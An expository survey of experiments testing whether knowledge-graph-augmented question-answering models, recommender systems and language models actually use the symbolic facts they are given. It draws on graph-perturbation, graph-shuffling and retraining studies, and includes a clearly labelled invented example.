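# Do neural-symbolic models use the symbolic knowledge they are given?

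## Symbolic knowledge in neural models, and what it means to use it

A neural-symbolic model combines a neural network, which learns numerical weights from examples, with symbolic knowledge, which consists of explicit facts or rules that a person can read and a program can manipulate. For example, a language model might be given a list of facts about everyday objects, or a network that classifies camera images might be given traffic rules. Developers usually credit the knowledge for some of the model's accuracy, and they point to it when they explain an answer.

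De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, observe that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and that people apply the term "neurosymbolic" to many kinds of integration. They prefer to reserve it for systems that combine neural learning with logical reasoning. The broader usage also includes models that only receive facts as input.

Much of the symbolic knowledge in these systems comes as a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a tutorial paper, defines this as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Each edge represents one fact, or triple, which consists of two entities and the named relation that joins them. For example, ConceptNet, a graph of commonsense facts, contains the triple (child, AtLocation, classroom). *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir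 and Fleuriot, 2023) reports that general-purpose graphs such as YAGO and DBpedia hold millions of entities and relations, but that every such graph is incomplete.

Whether the models use this knowledge became a research question in this form in 2020. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered the graphs behind question-answering and recommendation models to see whether performance suffered. In a workshop version of the paper, they used the term "neural-symbolic" models and said they believed they were the first to analyse such targeted changes.

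### How the knowledge reaches the model

In a graph-augmented model the knowledge graph is an extra input. Take multiple-choice question answering, as Raman and colleagues set it out. For each pair of a question *x* and a candidate answer *y*, a program extracts a small subgraph from the full graph, made up of the entities that the question and answer mention and the edges that go with them. A text encoder, typically a pretrained language model, turns the words into a vector **t**. A graph encoder turns the subgraph into a vector **g**. A small classifier *f* then takes the two vectors joined end to end and returns a score:

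*S*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(**t** ⊕ **g**)

The model picks the answer with the highest score. Designs differ mainly in the graph encoder. Many use attention, a set of learned weights over the paths in the subgraph, and developers present the most heavily weighted paths as the explanation for the answer. *SalKG* (2021) also describes a no-graph baseline, a matching model that has no graph encoder and whose classifier takes only the text vector as input. Comparing the full model with this baseline is the natural way to measure what the graph adds.

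Recommender systems use a different scoring step. They represent each user and each item as a vector and score a user-item pair by the inner product ⟨**u**, **v**⟩, the sum of the products of the vectors' matching components. They use the graph earlier, to compute the vectors. For example, a fact that links a film to its director can affect the film's vector. This is meant to help when the system has few or no recorded choices to learn from, as with a new film.

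A large language model needs no graph encoder, because a program can retrieve triples, write them out as text and put them into the prompt with the question. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) describes an early method of this kind, which requires no further training of the language model. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, mostly gave his models 50 triples per question. In the plainest of his seven formats, a triple reads "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea". The prompt also includes an instruction. Canedo's strict version tells the model to answer only from the supplied facts and to list the ones it used, while his permissive version lets the model add what it already knows. The difference matters because many of the same facts were probably in the model's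 training data, so it can answer from memory.

Rules usually come in at the other end of the network. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe predictors with two parts: a concept extractor, which is a network that maps the raw input to concepts, and an inference layer that applies the rules to those concepts. In their driving example the input is a dashcam image, the concepts include "pedestrian" and "red light", and the rule requires the car to stop if either is present. Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the inference layer returns "stop" with probability 0.92. More generally, in the probabilistic version of this design,

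*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over every combination of concepts *c* that yields *y* under the rules.

De Smet and De Raedt propose a formal definition of neurosymbolic inference that generalises this sum. It adds up, over all possible assignments of values to the symbols, the product of a logical function, which indicates whether the assignment satisfies the formula, and a belief function, which gives the network's weight for that assignment.

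Some systems apply their rules only during training. Semantic Loss adds a penalty to the training objective when the network assigns probability to combinations that break the rules. After training, the network runs without the rules. Other systems apply the rules in an inference layer, so the output depends on them, but the network may still have learned the wrong concepts. For example, a car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights will stop correctly even if its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights. Marconato and colleagues call this failure a reasoning shortcut.

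### Sensitivity, contribution and use of meaning

The claim that a model "uses" its knowledge can mean any of three things. The model shows *sensitivity* if changing the knowledge changes its output. The knowledge makes a *contribution* if the model is more accurate with it than without it. The model *uses the meaning* of the knowledge if its output depends on the content of the facts or rules, rather than on an incidental property such as the number of facts.

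A model can have one of these properties without the others. It can be sensitive to a graph that doesn't improve its accuracy, if the graph turns as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. With Semantic Loss, training on the rules may have made the network more accurate, yet deleting them at test time changes nothing because the loss is applied only during training. A language model may also use the meaning of a supplied fact without becoming more accurate, if it had already learned that fact. If the fact is false, using its meaning will make the model less accurate.

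One can measure a graph's contribution by deleting the graph from a trained model's input or by training a baseline without it from scratch. Deletion tends to overstate the contribution, because a model trained with the graph has learned to rely on it and may do badly without it, even where a model trained without a graph would have learned the answer from the text.

Faithful explanation is a separate issue because it concerns the explanation that accompanies an answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. A model could use the meaning of one fact but cite another in its explanation. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out,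 they instead assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

Canedo's proxy is the share of cited triples that match triples in the prompt. When he replaced the facts around the ones needed for the answer with unrelated material, accuracy barely changed (0.579 before, 0.583 after, on a scale from zero to one), while the share of matching citations fell from 0.914 to 0.888. The drop is small, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it. The proxy is also lenient, because a model can copy a triple correctly from the prompt and still have taken its answer from memory.

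### An invented example

The following models, facts and scores are invented. Only the question is borrowed, from a talk in which Raman and colleagues presented their paper: "Where does a child likely sit at a desk?" Keep two of the candidate answers, *schoolroom* (correct) and *furniture store*, and suppose that the graph holds three relevant facts:

- (child, AtLocation, schoolroom)
- (desk, AtLocation, schoolroom)
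- (desk, SoldAt, furniture store)

Each model adds a text score to a graph score and picks the answer with the higher total. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this additive form in a real model. This form is easier to follow than a classifier that mixes the text and graph vectors, because readers can see the graph's share of the total directly.

The *text-only model* does not use the graph, so its graph score is always zero. Its text encoder has learned that children sit at desks in schoolrooms, and it gives schoolroom a score of 2.0 and furniture store a score of 1.0.

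The other two models have weaker text encoders, which associate desks with furniture and score schoolroom 1.0 and furniture store 1.5. They need the graph to get the question right. The *edge counter* gives an answer one point for every edge that connects it to a word in the question, whatever the edge's label. The *relation reader* gives a point only for such edges labelled AtLocation, since the question is about where someone is.

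All three models choose schoolroom when given the original graph, so their accuracy would be the same. Three perturbations, or deliberate changes to the supplied knowledge, show how they differ. The first removes the graph. The second swaps the relations on the two desk edges, so that desks are sold at the schoolroom and located at the furniture store. The third adds a false fact, (child, SoldAt, furniture store). Each cell gives the total for schoolroom, then for furniture store.

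| | Text-only model | Edge counter | Relation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 2.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 3.0 / 1.5 |
| Graph removed | 2.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.5 (wrong) | 1.0 / 1.5 (wrong) |
| Relations swapped | 2.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 (wrong) |
| False fact added | 2.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 3.5 (wrong) | 3.0 / 1.5 |

Removing the graph identifies the text-only model, because its scores do not change. Removal does not distinguish the edge counter from the relation reader, since both then rely on their text scores and answer incorrectly. Swapping the relations does distinguish them. The edge counter still finds two edges for schoolroom and one for furniture store, but the relation reader now finds one location edge for each, so it follows its text score to the wrong answer. This error is evidence that the relation reader uses the relations, because a model that uses the facts it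 is given should go wrong when those facts are wrong.

The false fact reverses the pattern. It has nothing to do with where children sit, but it adds an edge, which is enough to change the edge counter's answer to furniture store. Anyone who ran only this test and looked only for sensitivity would conclude that the edge counter relies more on its knowledge than the relation reader does.

If a model performs equally well after a perturbation, this shows that it ignores the meaning of its knowledge only if the perturbation altered something that bears on the answer. Had the false fact been (child, AtLocation, furniture store), both models would have raised the score of furniture store by one point, so the size of the change would not have distinguished them. Likewise, swapping the two schoolroom edges would have changed nothing for either model, since both edges carry the same label.

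The example also shows how the two ways of removing a graph can give different results. When the graph is deleted, the edge counter and the relation reader get this question wrong, so the graph appears to contribute. But the text-only model, which is roughly what a well-trained baseline without a graph might look like, gets the question right, so the graph contributed nothing here relative to that baseline.

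Suppose the edge counter displays (child, AtLocation, schoolroom) as the explanation for its answer. A reader would find this plausible, and it is partly accurate, because the edge did add a point. But the word "AtLocation" had no influence on the score. A faithful explanation would be that schoolroom had two edges and furniture store had one.

### Why a gain in accuracy leaves the question open

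Papers that introduce a knowledge-based model commonly compare it with a model that lacks the knowledge. A higher score doesn't show that the new model used what the facts say, because a model like the edge counter could also score higher. Wang and colleagues found that a very small module, which does little more than add up weighted edges, could beat the elaborate graph encoders of its day on two question-answering benchmarks. Their module does take account of relation types when it sets the weights, so it lies between the two invented models. Counting edges does seem to be a use of the graph, since which things are connected is itself information, but it isn't the use that developers have in mind when they show a chain of named relations as the model's reasoning.

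A gain can also come from the mechanism that injects the facts. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of this mechanism from that of the knowledge itself, and criticized most earlier work for attending only to the mechanism. They tested ERNIE, a language model that mixes vectors for graph entities into its text processing, on Open Entity, a benchmark for assigning types to entities. Without added knowledge, the underlying language model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 73.56. ERNIE scored 75.33 with facts matched to the text and 75.37 with randomly chosen facts in both training and testing. Fu and colleagues took the 73.56 from the original ERNIE paper, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain, but they ran the matched and random versions themselves. They suggest that the model treats the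 injected facts as noise, and that noise during training can help in the same way as data augmentation.

Canedo first compared models given the facts and the strict instruction with models given neither. On questions that take three or four relations to answer, the facts appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 and 0.338 on a scale from zero to one. He later retracted the finding because the models without facts had been free to answer from memory, while the models with facts had been forbidden to. When he gave both groups the strict instruction, the facts instead raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147, though the second gain rests on 12 questions and is not statistically reliable.

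The corrected comparison has a baseline so low that almost any supplied fact looks valuable. When the models were told to use only the facts in the prompt, and it contained none, they scored 0.035 over all questions, against 0.299 when they could draw on memory. This matched comparison isolates the effect of the facts under that instruction, but it does not measure how much they add to what the models already know.

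Even with a fair baseline, a language model's correct answer could come from the supplied graph or from its training, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that standard correctness scores are insufficient, and it grades each answer by whether it derives fully from the graph, partly from the graph or entirely from the model's memory.

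## Corrupting the knowledge graph after training

To test whether a model depends on its knowledge graph, Raman and colleagues trained a graph-augmented model on the original graph, froze its weights so that it could not adapt, and then altered every edge in the graph before testing the model again. They reasoned that because people label the facts in a knowledge graph, a model that uses those facts the way a person does should do worse once the facts no longer make sense.

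They tried this on two tasks. For commonsense question answering, they tested two graph encoders. RN is a relation network that uses attention to weigh paths through the subgraph, and MHGRN builds a vector for each entity from the paths that end there. They paired both encoders with BERT-Base, an early and fairly small pretrained language model, and took the facts from ConceptNet. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers per question, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four answers each.

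For recommendation, Raman and colleagues tested KGCN, which blends each item's vector with those of its neighbours in the graph, and RippleNet, which spreads a user's known preferences outward along the edges. To simulate a shortage of recorded choices, they trained both systems on only 20% of the training set for Last.FM, which covers music listening, and 40% of the one for MovieLens-20M, which covers film ratings.

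### Five ways to corrupt a graph

Four of the perturbations follow simple rules. *Relation swapping* picks two edges at random and swaps their relations, so (child, AtLocation, classroom) might become (child, UsedFor, classroom). *Relation replacement* picks an edge and gives it the relation that a separate scoring program rates as least plausible. *Edge rewiring* keeps the relation but replaces the second entity with one that was not a neighbour of the first, which could produce (child, AtLocation, volcano). *Edge deletion* removes edges until only ten remain in the graph.

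The fifth method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the policy) improves its choices by trial and reward. The policy also replaces relations, but it is trained to keep the model's performance high while making the graph as implausible as possible. For each change, it samples an entity at random, picks one of its edges, and replaces that edge's relation with one from a shortlist of those that would make the graph least plausible. Testing the model after every change would take too much computation, so the method runs the frozen model and computes the reward only at intervals. For recommendation, the reward is the model's performance on validation data (data set aside for tuning). For question answering, the reward is higher when the model's probabilities for the candidate answers are closer to the correct answers, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between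 probability distributions.

### Measuring how much the graph has changed

To measure how far a corrupted graph had drifted from the original in meaning, Raman and colleagues defined the aggregated triple score:

ATS(*G*, *G*′) = (1 / |*T*′|) Σ *s*(*e*₁, *r*, *e*₂), summed over every triple (*e*₁, *r*, *e*₂) in *T*′

Here *G* is the original graph, *G*′ is the corrupted one and *T*′ is the set of triples in *G*′. The function *s* is the scoring program, which learns from *G* to estimate how likely a triple is to belong there, on a scale from zero to one. A corrupted graph with four triples scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 would have an ATS of 0.5, the average of those scores. The original ConceptNet scores about 0.94 instead of 1 because the scoring program is imperfect.

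Relation replacement lowered the score to 0.33 on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on OpenBookQA, and the learned policy lowered it slightly further. Relation swapping left it at 0.83 and 0.86, so swapping seems to damage the graph's meaning much less. This is probably because many edges share a few common relations, so many swaps exchange identical or similar labels. Edge deletion left the score above 0.92 on both benchmarks. The few remaining facts are true, and the score does not account for missing ones.

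Two further measures compare the structure of the graphs. One uses each entity's clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected to each other. The other uses each entity's degree, or number of edges. Both calculate each entity's value separately for each relation, average it over the relations, and compare these averages between the two graphs across all entities. Identical graphs score 1, and the score approaches 0 as the distance between the graphs grows.

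On the question-answering graphs, every perturbation brought the clustering score below 0.16 and the degree score below 0.01. Raman and colleagues take this as evidence of large structural change, but relation swapping and replacement alter only labels, without changing any connections. The distance also grows with the number of entities, so small differences across a large graph are enough to bring the score close to zero. The degree score is particularly hard to interpret. Swapping two labels leaves each entity with the same total number of edges, so by the published formula the score should hardly change, but it falls to 0.006 on CommonsenseQA. The accuracy results do not depend on any of these measures.

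### Results for question answering

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last three rows, Raman and colleagues left the graph intact and replaced vectors inside the model, either the one that summarises the subgraph or those that represent individual entities and relations.

| | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-graph baseline | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
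| Original graph | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edge deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned policy | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Subgraph vector set to zero | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |
| Random subgraph vector | 52.60 | 52.48 | 64.75 | 65.90 |
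| Random entity and relation vectors | 53.02 | 54.03 | 64.45 | 64.85 |

On CommonsenseQA the original graph adds 3.5 points for RN and 3.8 for MHGRN, and each of the four simple perturbations removes the whole gain. Relation swapping is the most informative of the four, because the edge counter from the invented example would have scored the same after it. Both models were therefore sensitive to the relations on this benchmark. This is some evidence that they used the meaning of the facts, though a frozen model might also do badly because it had not been trained on such combinations of entities and relations.

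Raman and colleagues also varied how much of the graph they corrupted. With relation replacement, MHGRN's performance fell to the no-graph baseline when they altered 60% of the edges. With relation swapping, it fell to the baseline only when they altered all of them. This fits the ATS figures, since replacement does more damage per edge.

On CommonsenseQA, four of the eight scores for the simple perturbations are exactly 53.42, although they come from different models and corruptions and each averages three runs. The paper doesn't explain this coincidence, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between the perturbations.

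On OpenBookQA, by contrast, the graph appears to add 4.8 points for RN and 6.0 for MHGRN, but no perturbation lowers accuracy by more than one point. Even when edge deletion leaves only ten edges in all of ConceptNet, so that almost no question can have a relevant fact in its subgraph, RN keeps its whole gain and MHGRN keeps nearly all of it. The facts available at test time therefore can't be the source of the gain.

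Setting the subgraph vector to zero supports this conclusion. A zero vector contains no information about the question or the answer, but the models still keep 58% and 73% of their apparent gain over the no-graph baseline. Training alongside a graph encoder may have improved the text encoder, or the baseline may have been weak. Zeroing the vector lowers scores by one or two points more than deleting edges does. This may be because edge deletion leaves the entities in place, so the graph encoder still produces a vector similar to those the classifier received in training, which never included a zero vector.

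It isn't surprising that the graph matters more on CommonsenseQA, whose creators built the questions from ConceptNet itself.

### Results for recommendation

AUC measures recommendation performance as the chance that the system ranks an item the user chose above one they did not choose. Random guessing gives 50%. For the last row, Raman and colleagues gave every entity a random set of neighbours.

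| | Last.FM, KGCN | Last.FM, RippleNet | MovieLens, KGCN | MovieLens, RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-graph baseline | 50.75 | 50.75 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| Original graph | 55.99 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relation swapping | 55.98 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relation replacement | 55.98 | 56.22 | 96.50 | 97.45 |
| Edge rewiring | 55.98 | 53.74 | 96.24 | 93.42 |
| Edge deletion | 50.96 | 45.98 | 90.36 | 90.22 |
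| Learned policy | 56.04 | 56.28 | 96.53 | 97.25 |
| Random neighbours | 55.91 | 51.04 | 96.21 | 92.11 |

Neither system needed correct relations. Swapping relations made no difference on MovieLens, and the largest loss in the table from swapping or replacing them is 0.12 points. The learned policy adds little to the argument here, because crude changes to the relations did little or no harm.

This may be less damning than it sounds, because in a graph of films, a system can often infer the relation from the entity at the end of an edge. An edge to "comedy", for example, almost certainly means genre, whatever its label. A system could therefore ignore the labels and perform almost as well, even if it made good use of which films share a genre or a director.

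The two systems differ in how much they depend on those connections. RippleNet loses 2.5 points on Last.FM and 4.0 on MovieLens when edges are rewired, and it falls most of the way to the baseline with random neighbours. So it does use information about what connects to what. Raman and colleagues suggest that it is more sensitive than KGCN because it takes the direction of edges into account. (They also describe its performance on MovieLens as completely unaffected by perturbation, but their own table supports this only for changes to the relations.)

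Rewiring the graph or using random neighbours barely changes KGCN's performance, but deleting the edges lowers it to about the baseline or below. One possible explanation is that KGCN learned during training to score item vectors mixed with other vectors, and does badly when there is nothing to mix in. If so, measuring the graph's contribution by deleting it would attribute 5.0 points on Last.FM and 6.3 on MovieLens to the facts, even though random connections provide almost all of that gain.

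Deletion lowers RippleNet's AUC on Last.FM by ten points to 46, well below the baseline. At that level, the model ranks items that users chose below the others more often than not. A system trained without a graph does better, so the drop is much larger than the graph's contribution.

### How much of this could be noise

Many of the differences are small. The OpenBookQA test set has only 500 questions, so one question is worth 0.2 points, and an accuracy of 67% has a standard error of about two points. Differences of up to a point between the original and corrupted graphs are therefore weak evidence either way, including RN's slight improvement under the learned policy. Comparing two graphs on the same frozen model and the same questions is more precise than the standard error suggests, because most answers stay the same, but three runs are still too few to rule out a small effect.

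The comparison with the no-graph baseline has a different problem. It involves separately trained models, so random variation in training can change the result. Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, trained MHGRN ten times on each benchmark with a larger text encoder. The models' test scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on OpenBookQA and 0.7 on CommonsenseQA. If Raman and colleagues' models varied as much, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 2.0 points on OpenBookQA and 0.6 on CommonsenseQA.

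By that rough measure, the gains of 3.5 and 3.8 points on CommonsenseQA are well above noise, and so is their loss after relation swapping. The gains on OpenBookQA are only two or three times the standard error, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain, as is the share that remains with a zero vector. If the true gain was much smaller than measured, the perturbations had less to remove.

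### What the learned policy can show

On CommonsenseQA, the learned policy produces a graph with about the lowest ATS of all, yet this graph preserves 52% of RN's gain and 56% of MHGRN's. Raman and colleagues take this result, along with the performance of plain relation replacement, as a sign that the models do not use the graph as a human would.

However, the policy receives a reward for keeping performance high, so its choice of relations can carry information about the task. Suppose the relation reader from the invented example, which gives a point for AtLocation edges, had also learned to give a point for NotDesires edges. The policy could then learn to replace (child, AtLocation, schoolroom) with (child, NotDesires, schoolroom), which would earn the same point. The new fact is nonsense to a person, but the model's score would still depend on the relation label.

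The results contain evidence that something like this happened. The learned policy and plain relation replacement both leave the graph's connections unchanged, and on CommonsenseQA they have nearly the same ATS, between 0.31 and 0.33. Yet accuracy is 1.8 points higher with the learned policy for RN and 3.3 points higher for MHGRN, and Raman and colleagues report that the improvement over replacement is statistically significant. The two graphs should work equally well if the models ignored labels, so it makes a difference which implausible label an edge has.

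The source of the reward also matters. For recommendation, the policy used validation data. For question answering, the paper does not state which questions supplied the reward. If they included the test questions, the policy could have fitted the graph to the answers later used to evaluate it. Using only training or validation questions would avoid this direct leak, but the policy could still find labels that suit the frozen model in general. Those labels would reappear in the test questions' subgraphs because all the questions draw on one ConceptNet.

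So the learned policy shows that a graph can help a model without making sense to people. This matters for explanations, because the model may display a nonsensical path that did raise its score. (In a small user study, raters found few of the displayed paths useful, whichever graph they came from.) The policy doesn't show that the labels are irrelevant to the model. Relation swapping and relation replacement test that more directly, because they aren't optimized with a reward for accuracy, and their results on CommonsenseQA suggest that the labels do matter.

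### Misuse of the graph or tolerance of errors

Raman and colleagues closed their conference talk with a flat "No", saying that graph-augmented models do not use the graph in a way that makes sense to humans. They were more cautious in their paper, where they wrote that the results raise doubts but also offered a more favourable reading, in which the models are robust to noisy graphs and can exploit even a small amount of signal. They also noted that ConceptNet contains wrong labels, and that changing relations sometimes corrects them.

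Robustness is useful because real knowledge graphs contain mistakes, but it can explain a result only if the corrupted graph retains some signal. Relation swapping on MovieLens leaves plenty of signal because it keeps every connection intact. RippleNet's results fit the robustness explanation fairly well, since the system tolerates wrong labels but performs worse when connections are lost.

That description does not fit the OpenBookQA results. Ten edges can't contain enough signal to support an advantage of about five points over the baseline, and a zero vector contains none, so it is more natural to say that the trained models did not need the graph. The CommonsenseQA results fit neither description neatly, because RN and MHGRN needed correct relations to keep their advantage.

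This one set of experiments shows three different patterns. I would give more weight to that variation than to any single conclusion about graph-augmented models.

### Giving each question another question's graph

Aglionby and Teufel instead left the facts true but shuffled the subgraphs between questions, so a question about a child at a desk might come with facts about rivers. They tested MHGRN and QA-GNN, which adds the text vector to the subgraph as an extra node. Both models used RoBERTa-Large, a stronger text encoder than BERT-Base.

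Unlike Raman and colleagues, Aglionby and Teufel shuffled the graphs before training. They retrained the models for each condition, and their published code comes with instructions to train and evaluate on the swapped datasets. The models were therefore given irrelevant graphs in training as well as in testing, and could learn to ignore them.

Shuffling the graphs hardly changed accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN scored 70.3% with the right graphs and 69.7% with shuffled ones, while MHGRN scored 69.7% and 69.1%. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN went from 63.0% to 65.2% and MHGRN from 66.0% to 65.5%. None of the four differences was statistically significant over ten training runs.

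This is good evidence that relevant facts contributed little or nothing to these models. The comparison is fairer than one with a no-graph baseline, since both versions have the same architecture and receive a graph of some kind. It is weaker evidence about whether a normally trained model uses its graph. A model that learns to rely on its text encoder alone when trained with a useless graph might still use a useful graph if trained with one. Testing that would require the frozen design, in which the model receives the wrong graph only after training.

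The difference in design may also help explain why Raman and colleagues' frozen models lost several points on CommonsenseQA when the relations changed, whereas Aglionby and Teufel's retrained models lost almost nothing with irrelevant graphs. The different text encoders are another likely reason. BERT-Base reached only 53% without a graph, which left more room for the facts to help, while the models with RoBERTa-Large reached about 69% even with irrelevant facts.

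Aglionby and Teufel restricted the text encoder to see whether the models would use the graph. First they stopped the text vector from going directly to the final classifier. They then also froze the text encoder so that it could not learn the task. Each cell gives accuracy with the right graphs, followed by accuracy with shuffled graphs.

| | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, unmodified | 70.26 / 69.72 | 62.98 / 65.24 |
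| QA-GNN, no direct text vector | 64.68 / 60.68 | 52.36 / 53.66 |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 / 19.50 | 40.70 / 25.26 |
| MHGRN, unmodified | 69.71 / 69.07 | 65.98 / 65.50 |
| MHGRN, no direct text vector | 24.66 / 19.64 | 42.56 / 31.96 |
| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 / 19.76 | 41.04 / 36.00 |

With both restrictions in place, QA-GNN does much better with the right graphs than with shuffled ones, where it scores at chance (20% with five answer choices, 25% with four). So the graphs contain usable information, and the model can learn to use it when it has little other information. In the unmodified model, the text encoder makes the graph information redundant.

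Restricting the models lowers accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 70% to 30%. Removing the direct text vector is enough to reduce MHGRN to about 25%. Aglionby and Teufel treat this as near chance, using 25% as the chance level for both benchmarks. Chance on CommonsenseQA is actually 20%, so the right graphs still help MHGRN a little. The OpenBookQA figures for some restricted models are rough, because their standard deviations across training runs were above ten points.

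Aglionby and Teufel were mainly concerned with explanation. If the answer depends mostly on the text encoder, a path taken from the graph encoder cannot faithfully explain it, however sensible the path looks. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) similarly concludes that the language model compensates for a weakly trained graph encoder, which makes the extracted explanations unreliable.

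Models may ignore the knowledge graph partly because the facts they receive are badly chosen, and they might use a better-chosen subgraph. *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, a 2025 Cambridge doctoral thesis supervised by Teufel, reports up to 39% higher accuracy from a better method of selecting the input graph.

### Related tests on newer models

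No one appears to have repeated Raman and colleagues' experiment directly in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work alters facts in the prompts of large language models.

In one such test, Canedo replaced the surrounding facts, and accuracy barely changed. The same was true for 48 questions that the models could not answer without supplied facts, where F1 rose by 0.015 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.066). Memory is unlikely to explain the stability on these questions. But Canedo kept the facts that lead to the answer, so a model that used exactly those facts would also have been stable. His test is closer to the irrelevant false fact in the invented example than to relation swapping.

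*The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to relation swapping. In its experiments, language models generated scientific hypotheses from small graphs of 15 to 18 triples. One condition scrambled the graph's relations but kept much of its wording. Gemini made the strongest and most stable use of the graph's structure, Llama-3.1-70B gained less from it, and Mistral-7B was weaker and more easily disrupted by the scrambled version. The results varied by model, as they did with the older graph encoders.

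## Training with false, random or no knowledge

Aglionby and Teufel shuffled subgraphs before training, and several other groups have also trained models on bad knowledge from the start. These models can adapt to the bad knowledge, so any remaining drop in accuracy measures how much the true knowledge contributes. When a frozen model is given bad knowledge, the drop measures how sensitive the model is to the change.

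However, retraining can hide a dependence on the facts. Suppose someone swapped the labels AtLocation and SoldAt throughout the graph before training the relation reader in the invented example. The reader would learn to give points for SoldAt edges instead and would be just as accurate, but it would still depend on the labels. So a model that does well after training on false facts may be ignoring them, or it may be using information that the falsification left intact. Unlike consistent renaming, random replacement destroys most of that information.

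### Ten recommenders on altered graphs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KG4RecEval*, applied this design to ten graph-based recommender systems. The systems date from 2016 to 2024 and include KGCN and RippleNet, which Raman and colleagues had tested in frozen form. The newest are KGRec (2023) and DiffKG (2024). The four datasets differ a good deal in how much they reveal about each user:

| | Users | Items | Recorded choices per user | Facts in the graph |
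|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M (films) | 6,038 | 3,498 | 95 | 378,151 |
| Amazon-Books | 20,474 | 4,553 | 12 | 46,522 |
| BX (books) | 17,860 | 14,910 | 4 | 151,500 |
| Last.FM (musicians) | 1,872 | 3,846 | 11 | 15,518 |

Most of these systems cannot run without a graph, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the original with two graphs that contained no knowledge. The *Interaction KG* holds only the users' recorded choices from the training data, written as facts such as (Mike, interact, Interstellar), each with its reverse. The *Self KG* links each item only to itself.

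They also damaged the original graph in increasing amounts, from 0 to 100%. In random distortion, they replaced both entities and the relation of each selected fact with random ones. In random deletion, they removed facts, entities or relations. They trained every system five times in each condition and averaged the results.

Their main measure of accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each user, the system ranks a list that mixes items the user chose with randomly sampled items the user had not rated. If the first chosen item comes second in the list, that user scores 1/2, and MRR is the average score over users.

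From this they compute KGER, short for "KG utilization efficiency in recommendation":

KGER = (*M*(*S*, *G*) − *M*(*S*, *G* − Δ)) / (Δ · *M*(*S*, *G*))

*S* is the system, *G* is the original graph, *G* − Δ is the altered graph and *M* is the accuracy measure, normally MRR. In the denominator, Δ is the share of the knowledge that was removed or falsified. For example, if a system has an MRR of 0.40 with its graph and 0.41 without it, Δ is 1 and KGER is (0.40 − 0.41) / (1 × 0.40) = −0.025, so the graph slightly lowered accuracy. If the MRR instead falls to 0.38 when half the facts are distorted, KGER is (0.40 − 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.40) = 0.10.

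Dividing by Δ puts partial and complete damage on one scale, but it also magnifies noise when the damage is partial. A chance loss of 1% of MRR gives a KGER of 0.01 when the whole graph has changed and 0.04 when only a quarter has. The results for complete damage are the easiest to interpret, because KGER then equals the share of MRR lost.

### Results without the graph

MRR rose in 19 of the 40 combinations of system and dataset when the Interaction KG replaced the original graph, including eight of the ten on Amazon-Books. The largest change was on Last.FM, where the CFKG system's MRR rose from 0.558 to 0.790, a KGER of −0.416. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not necessarily fall when the knowledge is removed.

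However, this substitute adds something as well as taking something away. It puts the users' choices into the graph, where a system can follow a path from one user through a shared film to another user with similar taste. An improvement could come from having that information in a convenient form, and it need not mean that the original facts were worthless. (This doesn't obviously explain CFKG's jump, because CFKG already merges the users' choices with its graph. The paper gives no specific reason for it.)

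The Self KG is a cleaner test because it adds nothing. MRR rose in only 10 of the 40 combinations and fell in 28. The median KGER is about 0.01, so the typical graph accounted for about 1% of a system's MRR.

A few graphs improved scores far more. On ML-1M, the Self KG lowered KGIN's score from 0.750 to 0.652 and KGRec's from 0.672 to 0.363. KGIN's 0.750 was the best score of any system on that dataset in these tests. On the other three datasets, a system with the Interaction KG scored best.

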